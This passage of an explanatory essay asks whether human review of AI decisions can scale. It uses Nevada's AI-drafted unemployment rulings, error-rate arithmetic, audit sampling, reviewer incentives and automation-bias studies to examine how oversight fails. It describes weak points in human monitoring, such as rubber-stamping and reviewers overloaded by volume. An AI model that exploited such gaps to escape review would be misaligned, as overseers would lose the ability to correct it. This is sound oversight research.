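# Whether human oversight of AI decisions can scale when reviewers cannot interpret the system

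## What human oversight of an AI decision involves

Human oversight of AI means that a person, called the reviewer, watches what an AI system decides or does, judges whether it is right, and can step in if it is not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, uses a definition with the same three parts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Public agencies rely on such oversight when software assesses benefit claims. Hospitals, lenders and employers also rely on it. Some laws require it, including the EU's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk.

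People trust human oversight in large part because they believe a reviewer will notice a wrong output and act on it. The EDPS warns that both organisations and the people affected by their systems may believe this without good reason.

### One appeal, from draft to signature

Nevada's unemployment agency offers a fairly complete example. When someone appeals a decision on benefits, an appeals referee hears evidence and testimony from all sides and issues a written ruling. The agency has bought a Google system to draft the ruling. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from March 2026, the system processes the hearing record and the documents, checks them against state law and produces a ruling, which the referee must approve. Accounts differ on when the agency started using the system. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns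 to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described it as already in use, the March 2026 article said the launch was a few weeks away, and a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent treated it as launched.

Suppose a hotel cook loses her job, the agency denies her benefits, saying she resigned, and she appeals. After the hearing, the system drafts a ruling against her and cites a statute. The referee compares the draft with the testimony, the documents and the law. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, explained in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (September 2024) that a referee who agrees with the draft signs and issues the decision, while one who disagrees revises it and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

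If the referee fails to catch a fact that the system invented and signs the decision, the error may survive a court challenge. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot replace the referee's judgement on questions of fact with its own.

Tests on old appeals found that the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and that it did not draw on all the documents in a case. Sewell said that the agency had fixed both faults. Errors like these differ in how a referee would find them, because looking up the statute exposes a wrong citation, but nothing in the tool's text points to a document it left out.

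### In the loop, on the loop, and afterwards

The terms for the reviewer's role are unsettled. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, in effect distinguish two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, whom they compare to a gate, the system produces no decision until the person contributes. With a human on the loop, whom they compare to a switch, the system issues decisions by default, and the person watches and can stop or change them. A computer that acts only if someone approves has a human in the loop. A computer that acts unless someone objects within thirty seconds has a human on the loop, even though the two screens might look almost the same.

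The Nevada referee is in the loop by this test, and would be even after signing every draft unread. Baum and Laux state that a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation is therefore accurate when it describes the tool as human-in-the-loop by design in its award submission, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), but that description establishes very little about the quality of the review.

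In review after the fact, someone goes through logs or finished decisions every day or every week and corrects how the system will behave in future. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read records of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers after the students have received them. Baum and Laux distinguish this kind of review by whether the person can intervene before the decision takes effect, so a delayed review doesn't necessarily belong in this class. If Nevada held back a week's rulings until a referee had gone through the batch, the referee could still stop a bad one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant position, over the loop, in which people set objectives and look at aggregate performance. This works well for large volumes of decisions, but people discover harm to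 any one claimant late.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort oversight arrangements by how much the person can change. They model the human as the outside source that a machine in computability theory stops to consult at certain points. In "trivial monitoring", which they count as on the loop, the person can only let the result through or halt it. In "endpoint action", the machine does its part and the person finishes the job. "Involved interaction" is a back-and-forth with no fixed limit. Baum and Laux would therefore count a referee who could only sign or refuse as in the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would call the same referee a trivial monitor.

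Baum and Laux's test is easier to apply, but the other classification separates refusing a draft from correcting it, which theirs does not. A reviewer need only recognise that something is wrong with a draft to refuse it, but must be able to do the task to correct it.

### Missed errors and false overrides

A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, the referee may remember a witness saying that the manager dismissed the cook, but still sign a confidently worded draft in which the cook resigned. A reviewer can also make a false override by rejecting or changing a correct output. The catch rate is the share of reviewed wrong outputs that the reviewer identifies.

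A hypothetical example shows why both kinds of failure matter. Nevada's contract requires a 90 percent success rate, which means that state workers judge nine in ten decisions to be correct. If a referee reviews 100 drafts, ten of them wrong, and corrects seven of those ten, the catch rate is 70 percent. But if the referee also makes nine of the 90 correct drafts wrong, the three missed errors and nine new ones produce twelve wrong rulings, compared with ten without review. The catch rate leaves out errors the referee introduces, so a referee who rejected every draft would have a catch rate of 100 percent.

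### Four conditions for a reviewer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a reviewer is effective at reducing risk if and only if four conditions hold. The paper draws on computer science, law, psychology and philosophy.

Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would achieve. The Nevada referee sat through the hearing and so knows the testimony well. But if the system skipped a letter in which the manager dismissed the cook, and the draft does not list the documents it was based on, a careful and honest referee could sign a wrong ruling with no indication that something was missing.

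Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An onlooker lacks it, as does a person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's actions by default. The referee formally has this power, but would lose it if the software issued rulings at midnight whether or not anyone had signed them. The EDPS cites the case of the British exam regulator Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was used.

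Self-control is the reviewer's ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does work so dull that a normal person's attention drifts. For example, a reviewer on the thirtieth draft of the afternoon may know that a statute needs looking up and intend to do it, but sign the draft without doing so.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A malicious reviewer does not, but conflicting duties are a more common problem, such as when the same referee has to catch errors and clear a backlog. Sterz and colleagues also point out that accountability can backfire. A reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. Nevada's plan to investigate each disagreement between referee and tool is a sensible way to find faults in the tool, but it could also discourage overrides if referees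 see the investigations as scrutiny of themselves.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A referee who could not have known about the skipped letter is therefore not to blame for the ruling, even with their signature on it. How much knowledge or power is "sufficient" depends on the context, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave that open. Their conditions can show why a review failed, but not whether five minutes per case is enough.

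### Errors that a person can detect

In the summer of 2025, researchers from several disciplines met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre, to work on these problems. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on the meeting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, March 2026) presents the framework that grew out of the meeting, which defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

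One account describes three increasingly demanding forms of human oversight. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection requires the person to identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to intervene on errors and leave good outputs alone, well enough that human and machine together outperform either one. Error detection is closest to a referee's job, and its success depends on whether the errors are detectable, the overseer can detect them, and the interventions work.

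Sterz and colleagues include detectable errors in their list of what a reviewer must have. This matters because whether anyone can detect an error depends heavily on the system and its records, not only on how well reviewers are chosen and trained. Any referee with access to the statutes can find a wrong citation. But better legal training would not help a referee notice the skipped letter, which comes to light only if the referee remembers it or the record shows which documents the system used.

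Defining effectiveness by results also requires evidence of those results. Nevada's award submission lists decision times cut by up to 75 percent, federal timeliness benchmarks exceeded, and more consistent decisions, but not how many wrong drafts referees caught. Referees could achieve good speed figures whether they reviewed the drafts carefully or rubber-stamped them.

### Four ways of being unequipped

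People often say that reviewers are "not equipped" to oversee AI, and the phrase covers at least four different problems with different remedies.

The simplest problem is that a reviewer may have too little time to find out whether an output is right. Carl Stanfield, the Nevada agency's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that a hearing can last up to five hours and that a referee spends three to five minutes checking the draft. A spokesperson later told The Nevada Independent that the check takes 10 to 30 minutes. Neither is enough time to reread the transcript of a five-hour hearing, so the referee has to rely on memory. Stanfield said the check works because the referee was at the hearing. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services objected in Gizmodo that the system saves time only if the review is "very cursory". That seems right for weighing the evidence but less so for writing the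 decision letter, where a draft can save real work.

Some reviewers know too little about the subject. To verify that an unfamiliar statute is the right one for a case, a referee has to know which other provisions might apply instead. Stanfield said that the tool can find law a referee may never have seen before, and that the referee then simply verifies that it is the right law for the case. Even an experienced referee may lack training in detecting AI failures. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, distinguish oversight experts, who have this training, from domain experts, who can judge the output.

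Even an expert reviewer with plenty of time may be unable to judge a decision with too little information about what the system did. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across several systems. Matthew Dahl, a Yale doctoral student who has studied AI tools for legal research, told Gizmodo that officials or a court could find it difficult to pinpoint where and why an error arose.

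Finally, the task may be beyond the person's ability because it is too fast or too difficult. Baum and Laux describe automatic emergency braking as too fast for a person to correct in the moment. Chiodo and colleagues observe that people may struggle to oversee systems whose abilities exceed their own, and the editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* (2024) concludes that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts. Nevada's referees, by contrast, decided such appeals without the tool and could do so again with enough time.

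### Three senses of scale

Scaling oversight also has more than one meaning, one of which is reviewing more decisions. When the pandemic reached Nevada in 2020, weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000, and the backlog of appeals passed 40,000. Stanfield said hiring was not necessarily the answer, because referees need specialised legal knowledge. Review capacity is the number of cases the available reviewers can properly examine in a given time. A machine that drafts a ruling in two minutes raises that capacity only to the extent that properly checking a ruling takes less time than producing one.

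Decisions can also become harder while their number stays the same. In Nevada, a simple determination takes 15 minutes to write, while a case with several witnesses takes up to a day. On some harder tasks, the system does better than any available reviewer, and ten more reviewers of the same ability might add little.

In the remaining sense, scaling means overseeing longer chains of steps. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, files or email. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) says the person overseeing an agent has two jobs, with roots in aviation and autonomous weapons: preventing unintended harm and authorising consequential actions. If Nevada's tool were an agent, it might request payroll records from the employer, choose the relevant documents, draft the ruling and order the payment. If it obtained the wrong employee's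 records at the start, the ruling the referee received would still match the file.

A designer can require human approval before every step of an agent's long task, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "impossible by construction". But the reviewer sees one action at a time, and a task can go wrong through steps that each look reasonable. Someone on the loop, who watches the agent work, needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and someone who reviews the work afterwards needs a record of what the agent did. The same person may hold different positions for different actions. The referee, for example, might have to approve the payment, be able to interrupt the request for records, and have no part in choosing the documents.

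## How many errors get past a fixed number of reviewers

The number of wrong decisions that get past review depends on how many decisions a system makes, how often it is wrong, how many of its decisions a person looks at, and how well that person spots errors. Call these N (decisions), p (the error rate), s (the share reviewed) and c (the catch rate). The system makes N × p errors. If reviewers pick cases without regard to which are likely to be wrong, a share s of the errors reaches them, and they identify a share c of those. The number of errors missed is therefore

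N × p × (1 − s × c)

If an agency's system makes 10,000 decisions a day and 2 percent are wrong, it makes 200 errors a day. Ten reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking, at three minutes a case, can cover 1,200 cases, or 12 percent. About 24 of the errors will be among those cases, so even perfect reviewers would let about 176 through. If reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors in the cases they check, a rate assumed here for illustration, they find about 14 and about 186 get through.

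If better training raised the reviewers' catch rate from 60 to 90 percent, they would find only about seven more errors a day, because 88 percent of the errors never reach them.

The agency could instead have someone look at every decision before it takes effect. It could then truthfully say that a human is in the loop for all 10,000, but each decision would get 21.6 seconds of a reviewer's time.

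### When review adds errors

The formula counts only missed errors, but reviewers also make false overrides, changing decisions that were correct. The 1,200 random cases include 1,176 correct decisions. If reviewers wrongly change 5 percent of these, they introduce about 59 errors while fixing about 14. The day ends with roughly 244 wrong decisions, compared with 200 without any review.

The condition for review to do more good than harm follows directly. Among the reviewed cases, a share p is wrong and reviewers correct a share c of those. A share 1 − p is right, and they spoil some fraction f of those. Review reduces the number of errors only if c × p is greater than f × (1 − p), or

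f < c × p / (1 − p)

In the example, the limit is 1.2 percent, so reviewers can spoil at most about one correct decision in 82. This limit doesn't depend on the share of decisions reviewed, so hiring more people of the same ability doesn't help. Twenty reviewers would correct twice as many errors, spoil twice as many correct decisions, and leave 289 decisions wrong.

The limit also falls as the system improves. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of errors can spoil up to 6.7 percent of correct outputs before they do net harm if the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, but only 0.12 percent if it is wrong 0.2 percent of the time. A reviewer whose performance stays the same can therefore go from useful to harmful as the system improves. The inequality gives one reason to doubt that adding a person is a "safe harbor" against the risks of full automation, which managers widely assume, according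 to Zanardelli (2025) in *The human-machine paradox*.

The analysis so far treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a missed error does several times as much harm as a false override, the limit rises by the same multiple, and random review in the example reduces total harm once a missed error is a little over four times as harmful as a false override. That ratio is plausible when the error is a fraudulent payment and a false override delays an honest one by a day. It is less plausible in a benefits appeal, where a false override may deny someone money they are owed.

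### Four ways to spend sixty hours

The agency can change which cases its reviewers see and how long they spend on each. The table compares some options, assuming a 60 percent catch rate and a 5 percent false override rate wherever reviewers have three minutes per case. For the 21.6-second review, the assumed catch rate is 20 percent and the false override rate is 1 percent, on the guess that hurried reviewers override fewer decisions, both wrong and correct.

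| Use of the 60 hours | Errors corrected | New mistakes | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 1,200 random cases | 14.4 | 58.8 | 244.4 |
| All 10,000 cases, 21.6 seconds each | 40 | 98 | 258 |
| 1,200 cases chosen by a good risk score | 84 | 53 | 169 |

Thin review, in which someone glances at every case, needs to catch only 7.2 percent of errors to match the 14 found by careful review of a random sample. If each extra second on a case adds slightly less to the chance of catching an error than the one before, spreading the time over all the cases always finds more errors than concentrating it. But thin review fails when reviewers need more time to judge a case than they have. If opening the file and reading the claim takes 30 seconds, a reviewer with 21.6 seconds per case cannot judge any of them. Most decisions that rest on a case file probably require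 some minimum time. Thin review also exposes all 9,800 correct decisions to false overrides, which is why it comes out worst in the table despite correcting more errors than the random sample.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. This suggests that quality declines as time per case shrinks, but examiners spend hours on an application, so we can't infer what happens at 21.6 seconds.

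A risk score ranks cases by how likely each is to be wrong. Suppose the 1,200 highest-scoring cases contain 70 percent of the errors. Reviewers now see 140 wrong decisions and 1,060 correct ones. They correct 84 of the wrong decisions and spoil 53 of the correct ones. At the end of the day 169 decisions are wrong, including 60 among the 8,800 cases that nobody opens. The people, hours and skill are the same as in the random sample, but reviewers now correct more errors than they introduce, because almost 12 percent of what they see is wrong instead of 2 percent. The score does have to be fairly accurate, because if the reviewed set contained less than about 46 percent of the errors, these reviewers would again introduce more errors than they corrected.

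### How much review two similar systems need

Many systems can supply their own score by stating how confident they are. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audit cases. In each case, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states its confidence in the answer. The paper's evaluation method, READY, accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. The researchers chose each agent's threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

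GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to reach a combined accuracy target of 76 percent, clinicians had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. For an agency with 10,000 cases a day, the difference would be 960 extra reviews, which would require eight more reviewers even if each review took only three minutes. Across all 16 agents, accuracy barely predicted how well an agent's confidence ranked its answers.

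Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would produce the right answer 90 percent of the time, whichever cases it received. No clinician reviewed cases in the study, and the paper acknowledges that cases an agent is unsure of may be harder for people too. The researchers also calculated how accurate clinicians would have to be for each model to meet the target. Sonnet 5 would need clinicians who were right 67.7 percent of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5 percent. If clinicians were right 75 percent of the time, only Sonnet 5 would meet the target.

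The exact gap between the two agents is somewhat uncertain because some agents use only a handful of confidence values, so their available thresholds are far apart and may overshoot the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right, yet Qwen needed review of 61.9 percent of cases and MiniMax 33.9 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used five values, could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case. At a higher target of 85 percent, every agent needed review of more than 90 percent of its cases, largely because the reviewers were assumed to be wrong one time in ten.

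### Reviewing what is hardest to undo

A score for the likelihood of error does not measure how much harm the error would do. Suppose that 500 of the agency's 10,000 decisions are hard to reverse, and that an error in one of them does 50 units of harm, compared with one unit for an ordinary error. If the system is wrong 2 percent of the time on both kinds of decision, ten of the 200 errors are in the hard-to-reverse group, and they do 500 of the day's 690 units of harm. Reviewing all 500 decisions takes 25 hours, catches six errors and prevents 300 units of harm. Selecting decisions by risk score prevents about 290 units if the score works equally well on both kinds, but takes the full 60 hours. An agency with a decent score could do better than either method by multiplying each decision's chance of error by the harm an error would do, and reviewing the decisions with the highest results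 first.

False overrides can also cancel out the benefit of review. Reviewers of the 500 would wrongly stop about 25 correct decisions. This does little harm if it delays a payment by a day, but if it means refusing an urgent operation, those 25 mistakes could do far more damage than the six corrections prevent. The reviewer's intervention therefore has to be reversible, as well as the system's decision.

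The cost of a human check matters in a similar way. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares strategies in simulations where an AI system is right 80 percent of the time and a human check always reveals the truth. The best strategy relied mostly on people when human checks were cheap and used almost no human checks when they were expensive. Selective checking brought the largest gains when costs were between these extremes. The simulated people never overrode a correct AI decision, and the gains would be smaller with people who do.

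### What a clean audit establishes

Reviewing only the riskiest cases reveals little about the rest, so the agency needs a random sample to estimate their error rate. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once p passes about 1 percent. The auditor can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is under about 1 percent. When a sample contains no errors, the usual shortcut for calculating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the sample size.

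An auditor who checks a sample of 300 cases learns about as much about the error rate in ten million decisions as in 10,000, and at three minutes a case the work takes 15 hours. Auditing can therefore keep up with growth in volume when case-by-case review can't. An audit can show that a system is bad enough to switch off, or that it probably isn't, but it doesn't fix individual decisions. At 10,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 1 percent would still mean 100 wrong decisions a day, and the audit would correct none of them.

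A clean sample of 300 decisions bounds the error rate at about 1 percent only if the auditor recognises every error. If a fraction p of decisions are wrong and the auditor catches a fraction c of those, each sampled decision is flagged with probability p × c, so the bound becomes about 3 / (300 × c). It rises to 1.7 percent if the auditor catches 60 percent of errors, and to 10 percent if the auditor catches 10 percent. In the running example, where 2 percent of decisions are wrong, an auditor who catches one error in ten would report a clean sample more than half the time.

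Auditors also raise false alarms. An auditor who wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct decisions would flag about 18 of the 300 cases, but fewer than four of those would be real errors. The agency would then conclude that its system was wrong 6 percent of the time, so someone has to check the flagged cases again, more carefully.

The formula requires c, which is hard to measure from ordinary samples because they contain so few errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates this problem for automated graders. If 2 percent of items are defective, a proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. This is a major reason to use seeded errors, which are known errors that an organisation hides among the real cases.

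The calculation also assumes that the sampled cases are independent. Chatrath and colleagues require evaluators to treat cases from the same patient, customer or site as a group, because 300 decisions about 30 patients carry less information than 300 decisions about 300 patients. A clean result applies only to the system as it was when the auditor drew the sample, so if the agency later updates the model, it has to start again.

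### When decisions outgrow the reviewers

So far the volume has stayed at 10,000 a day. Several papers from 2026 examine what happens when it grows, and they reach pessimistic conclusions in rather different ways.

Naito multiplies the number of submissions by the time each needs and compares the result with the reviewers' available time. The agency in the example has 30,000 minutes of work and 3,600 minutes of reviewer time, so it already has about eight times as much work as its reviewers can do. Naito proves that if the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work will eventually exceed capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. At 30 percent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth.

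The mathematics is elementary, as Naito says, and the result depends entirely on the growth assumption. If reviewing capacity grew by the same percentage as the workload, reviewers would never be overloaded. Naito thinks it unrealistic to expect the number of trained reviewers to grow that fast, and limits the argument to places where anyone can submit as much as they like, such as patent offices, courts and journals. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. One month's figure does not establish a trend. The argument does not cover hospitals that control their own caseload or outputs that a machine can verify.

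More errors can get through even when AI improves. In one of Naito's examples, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. With a fixed team of reviewers, the increase is slightly larger. The agency in the running example would make 30,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong. Its ten reviewers would still cover 1,200 cases but now find only about seven errors, so missed errors would rise from 186 to 293, or by 58 percent.

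Whether this is worse depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 20,000 cases. Counting only missed errors, the share of decisions that are wrong after review falls by almost half. If people used to decide those cases and got 3 percent of them wrong, the change is an improvement. If the cases exist only because AI made them cheap to file, the extra errors add harm. Naito argues that the absolute number is what matters when errors are severe or irreversible, which seems right for dangerous drugs but less so for routine payments.

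#### Whether review capacity is really fixed

The assumption that reviewers can't keep up can be tested at ICLR, a large machine learning conference whose submissions have grown quickly. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found that the number of reviews kept pace, at about four per paper since 2021, but reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers report less confidence in them. The reviews may have lost some depth, but length and confidence are weak measures of quality, so this evidence is suggestive at most. It is also unclear how much of the extra reviewing humans did. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated.

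Gan also models what happens when software does part of the checking. If software can do a share m of the checking at any volume, the share of outputs that get checked is m plus (1 − m) times the proportion of the remaining work that people can cover. The agency's reviewers can cover 12 percent of the whole workload. If software did half the checking, the same reviewers could cover 24 percent of the rest, and the share checked would rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 62 percent. For coding agents, Jarmak similarly advises sending each kind of defect to the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Gan's model doesn't estimate how many errors the checks find.

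Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, expect automated checks to weaken human review. They consider software teams in which AI agents write code, automated tests run on every change, and a person must approve each change. When changes arrive faster than the person can understand them, they argue, the person starts to approve whatever has passed its tests. Adding more tests makes this worse, because test results are quicker to read than the code. Each change still has a recorded approval, but nobody has both the authority to approve it and enough understanding to answer for it. They call this a responsibility vacuum.

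Romanchuk and Bondar argue that careful review turns into ritual suddenly, rather than by degrees, once decisions outnumber what a reviewer can verify by some ratio τ. The agency in the example produces 8.3 times as many decisions as its reviewers can examine, but nobody can say whether that is past the threshold, because Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate τ and say that their argument doesn't need a value. That is fair if they are claiming only that enough volume will overwhelm anyone, but it doesn't much help a manager who has to decide how many changes to send to each reviewer. They also assume that the collapse is sudden, while the patent evidence looks more like a gradual decline.

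Their conclusion also depends on the rule that a person must approve every decision individually. They suggest three alternatives: slow the agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system act on its own authority and hold the organisation liable. An audit sample fits the second well. Their argument is also more about responsibility than accuracy. More tests could reduce bugs while leaving fewer people who understand the code, so Gan's model and theirs could both be right.

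#### What a check costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that AI makes work steadily cheaper, but that a person still has to check whether it was done properly. They calculate the cost of verification by multiplying the verifier's wage by the time it takes for the result to become clear, then dividing by the verifier's experience. A compiler reveals an error in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experienced people judge faster but cost more, and if their wages rise faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive. The paper counts a task as verifiable if checking it costs less than the most anyone would pay for the check.

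If the agency's reviewers cost $40 an hour, a three-minute check costs $2 and 1,200 random checks cost $2,400. Those checks find about 14 errors, at about $167 each. Using the good risk score to choose which cases to check lowers this to $29. If the system's error rate fell to 0.2 percent, random checking would cost about $1,667 per error found. Many organisations would stop checking at that point, and they would be right to if the mistakes cost little.

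Catalini and colleagues reach their more dramatic conclusions by also assuming that AI work nobody can afford to verify produces nothing of value and consumes resources. Under that assumption, human checking limits what the economy gains from AI. But 98 percent of the agency's 8,800 unreviewed decisions are correct. The model also treats each task as either affordable to verify or not, which leaves out checking 300 cases to learn about 10,000. Their worry is well founded where the auditor can't tell a good output from a bad one until years later, because sampling doesn't help there.

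### Paying someone to stay alert

The calculations above take the catch rate as given, but it depends on the reviewer's effort, which depends on what the reviewer gains from it. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied this in 2025. Their central result, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, is that keeping a person vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more reliable. An employer may then rationally delay using the better system, drop human review and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

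*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if a reviewer's pay depends only on how many final outputs are right, the reward needed to motivate the same effort grows as the AI's errors become rarer. Suppose the employer pays the reviewer for each correct output. If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves every output unread collects 98 percent of the money, because effort affects the pay only in the other 2 percent of cases. If errors become ten times rarer, the reward for a correct output has to be ten times larger to motivate the same effort. Better-designed bonus schemes that still depend only on the number of correct outputs can slow this growth but not stop it.

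Some of the model's assumptions are restrictive. Reviewers care only about money and effort, not professional pride or the fear of being blamed for a disaster. Their pay can't be negative. An employer that could impose a huge fine for each missed error could restore the incentive without a huge wage bill, though it might struggle to recruit. Reviewers in the model also never spoil a correct output, so extra effort always helps. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them, because the employer then controls how often effort earns a bonus.

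How closely reviewers look also depends on what they believe about the system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with limited time who can either examine each project closely or get through more of them. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result. A worker who overrates the AI cuts back their own effort too far, and over some range a more capable AI makes the joint result worse. Underrating the AI is less dangerous because its improvements still help, though more slowly.

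Vishnoi (2026) models a worker who chooses what to hand to an AI and how hard to check the result. In the model, very small differences in how well people can verify lead to sharply different choices about how much to delegate and check. An agency that plans for an average catch rate of 60 percent may therefore have some reviewers who examine their cases closely and others who barely check theirs.

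## Why reviewers go along with a wrong machine and lose the skill to check it

A reviewer who has enough time and wants to be careful can still approve a wrong output. They may follow the system's recommendation despite evidence against it, overlook an error because errors are rare, or have lost the skill to recognise one. Much of the research on this comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

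### Seeing the machine's answer first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose the Nevada referee opens the draft ruling before deciding whether the hotel cook resigned or was dismissed. The referee then starts from "she resigned" and looks for reasons to depart from it, rather than weighing the testimony to reach an answer. The referee readily accepts testimony that fits the draft and needs stronger testimony to reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research that found people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own.

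Reviewers can go along with a wrong machine without trusting it more than they would a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how far radiologists follow wrong ratings. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and with each mammogram they saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below is the average of the other two, weighted by the 28 correct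 and 12 wrong ratings.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were right 70 percent of the time, so the two less experienced groups would have done better by copying every one. The most experienced group gained almost nothing by using its own judgment. On average, it corrected between five and six of the 12 wrong suggestions but gave wrong ratings in about five of the 28 cases where the suggestion was right.

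These figures do not apply directly to hospitals. As Sánchez points out, the AI system was simulated, its 30 percent error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the result. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping people rather than wrong ones misleading them.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that compared wrong advice with no advice. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that enough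 expertise can protect a reader from some kinds of false alarm.

Reviewers can also defer to an AI when it flags nothing. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with AI. The study used a set of cases with unusually many errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A referee could similarly overlook the letter missing from the cook's draft ruling.

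### Doctors advised by a language model

Language models give advice in fluent prose, and doctors can usually choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, that tested whether wrong advice still misleads doctors under these conditions. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

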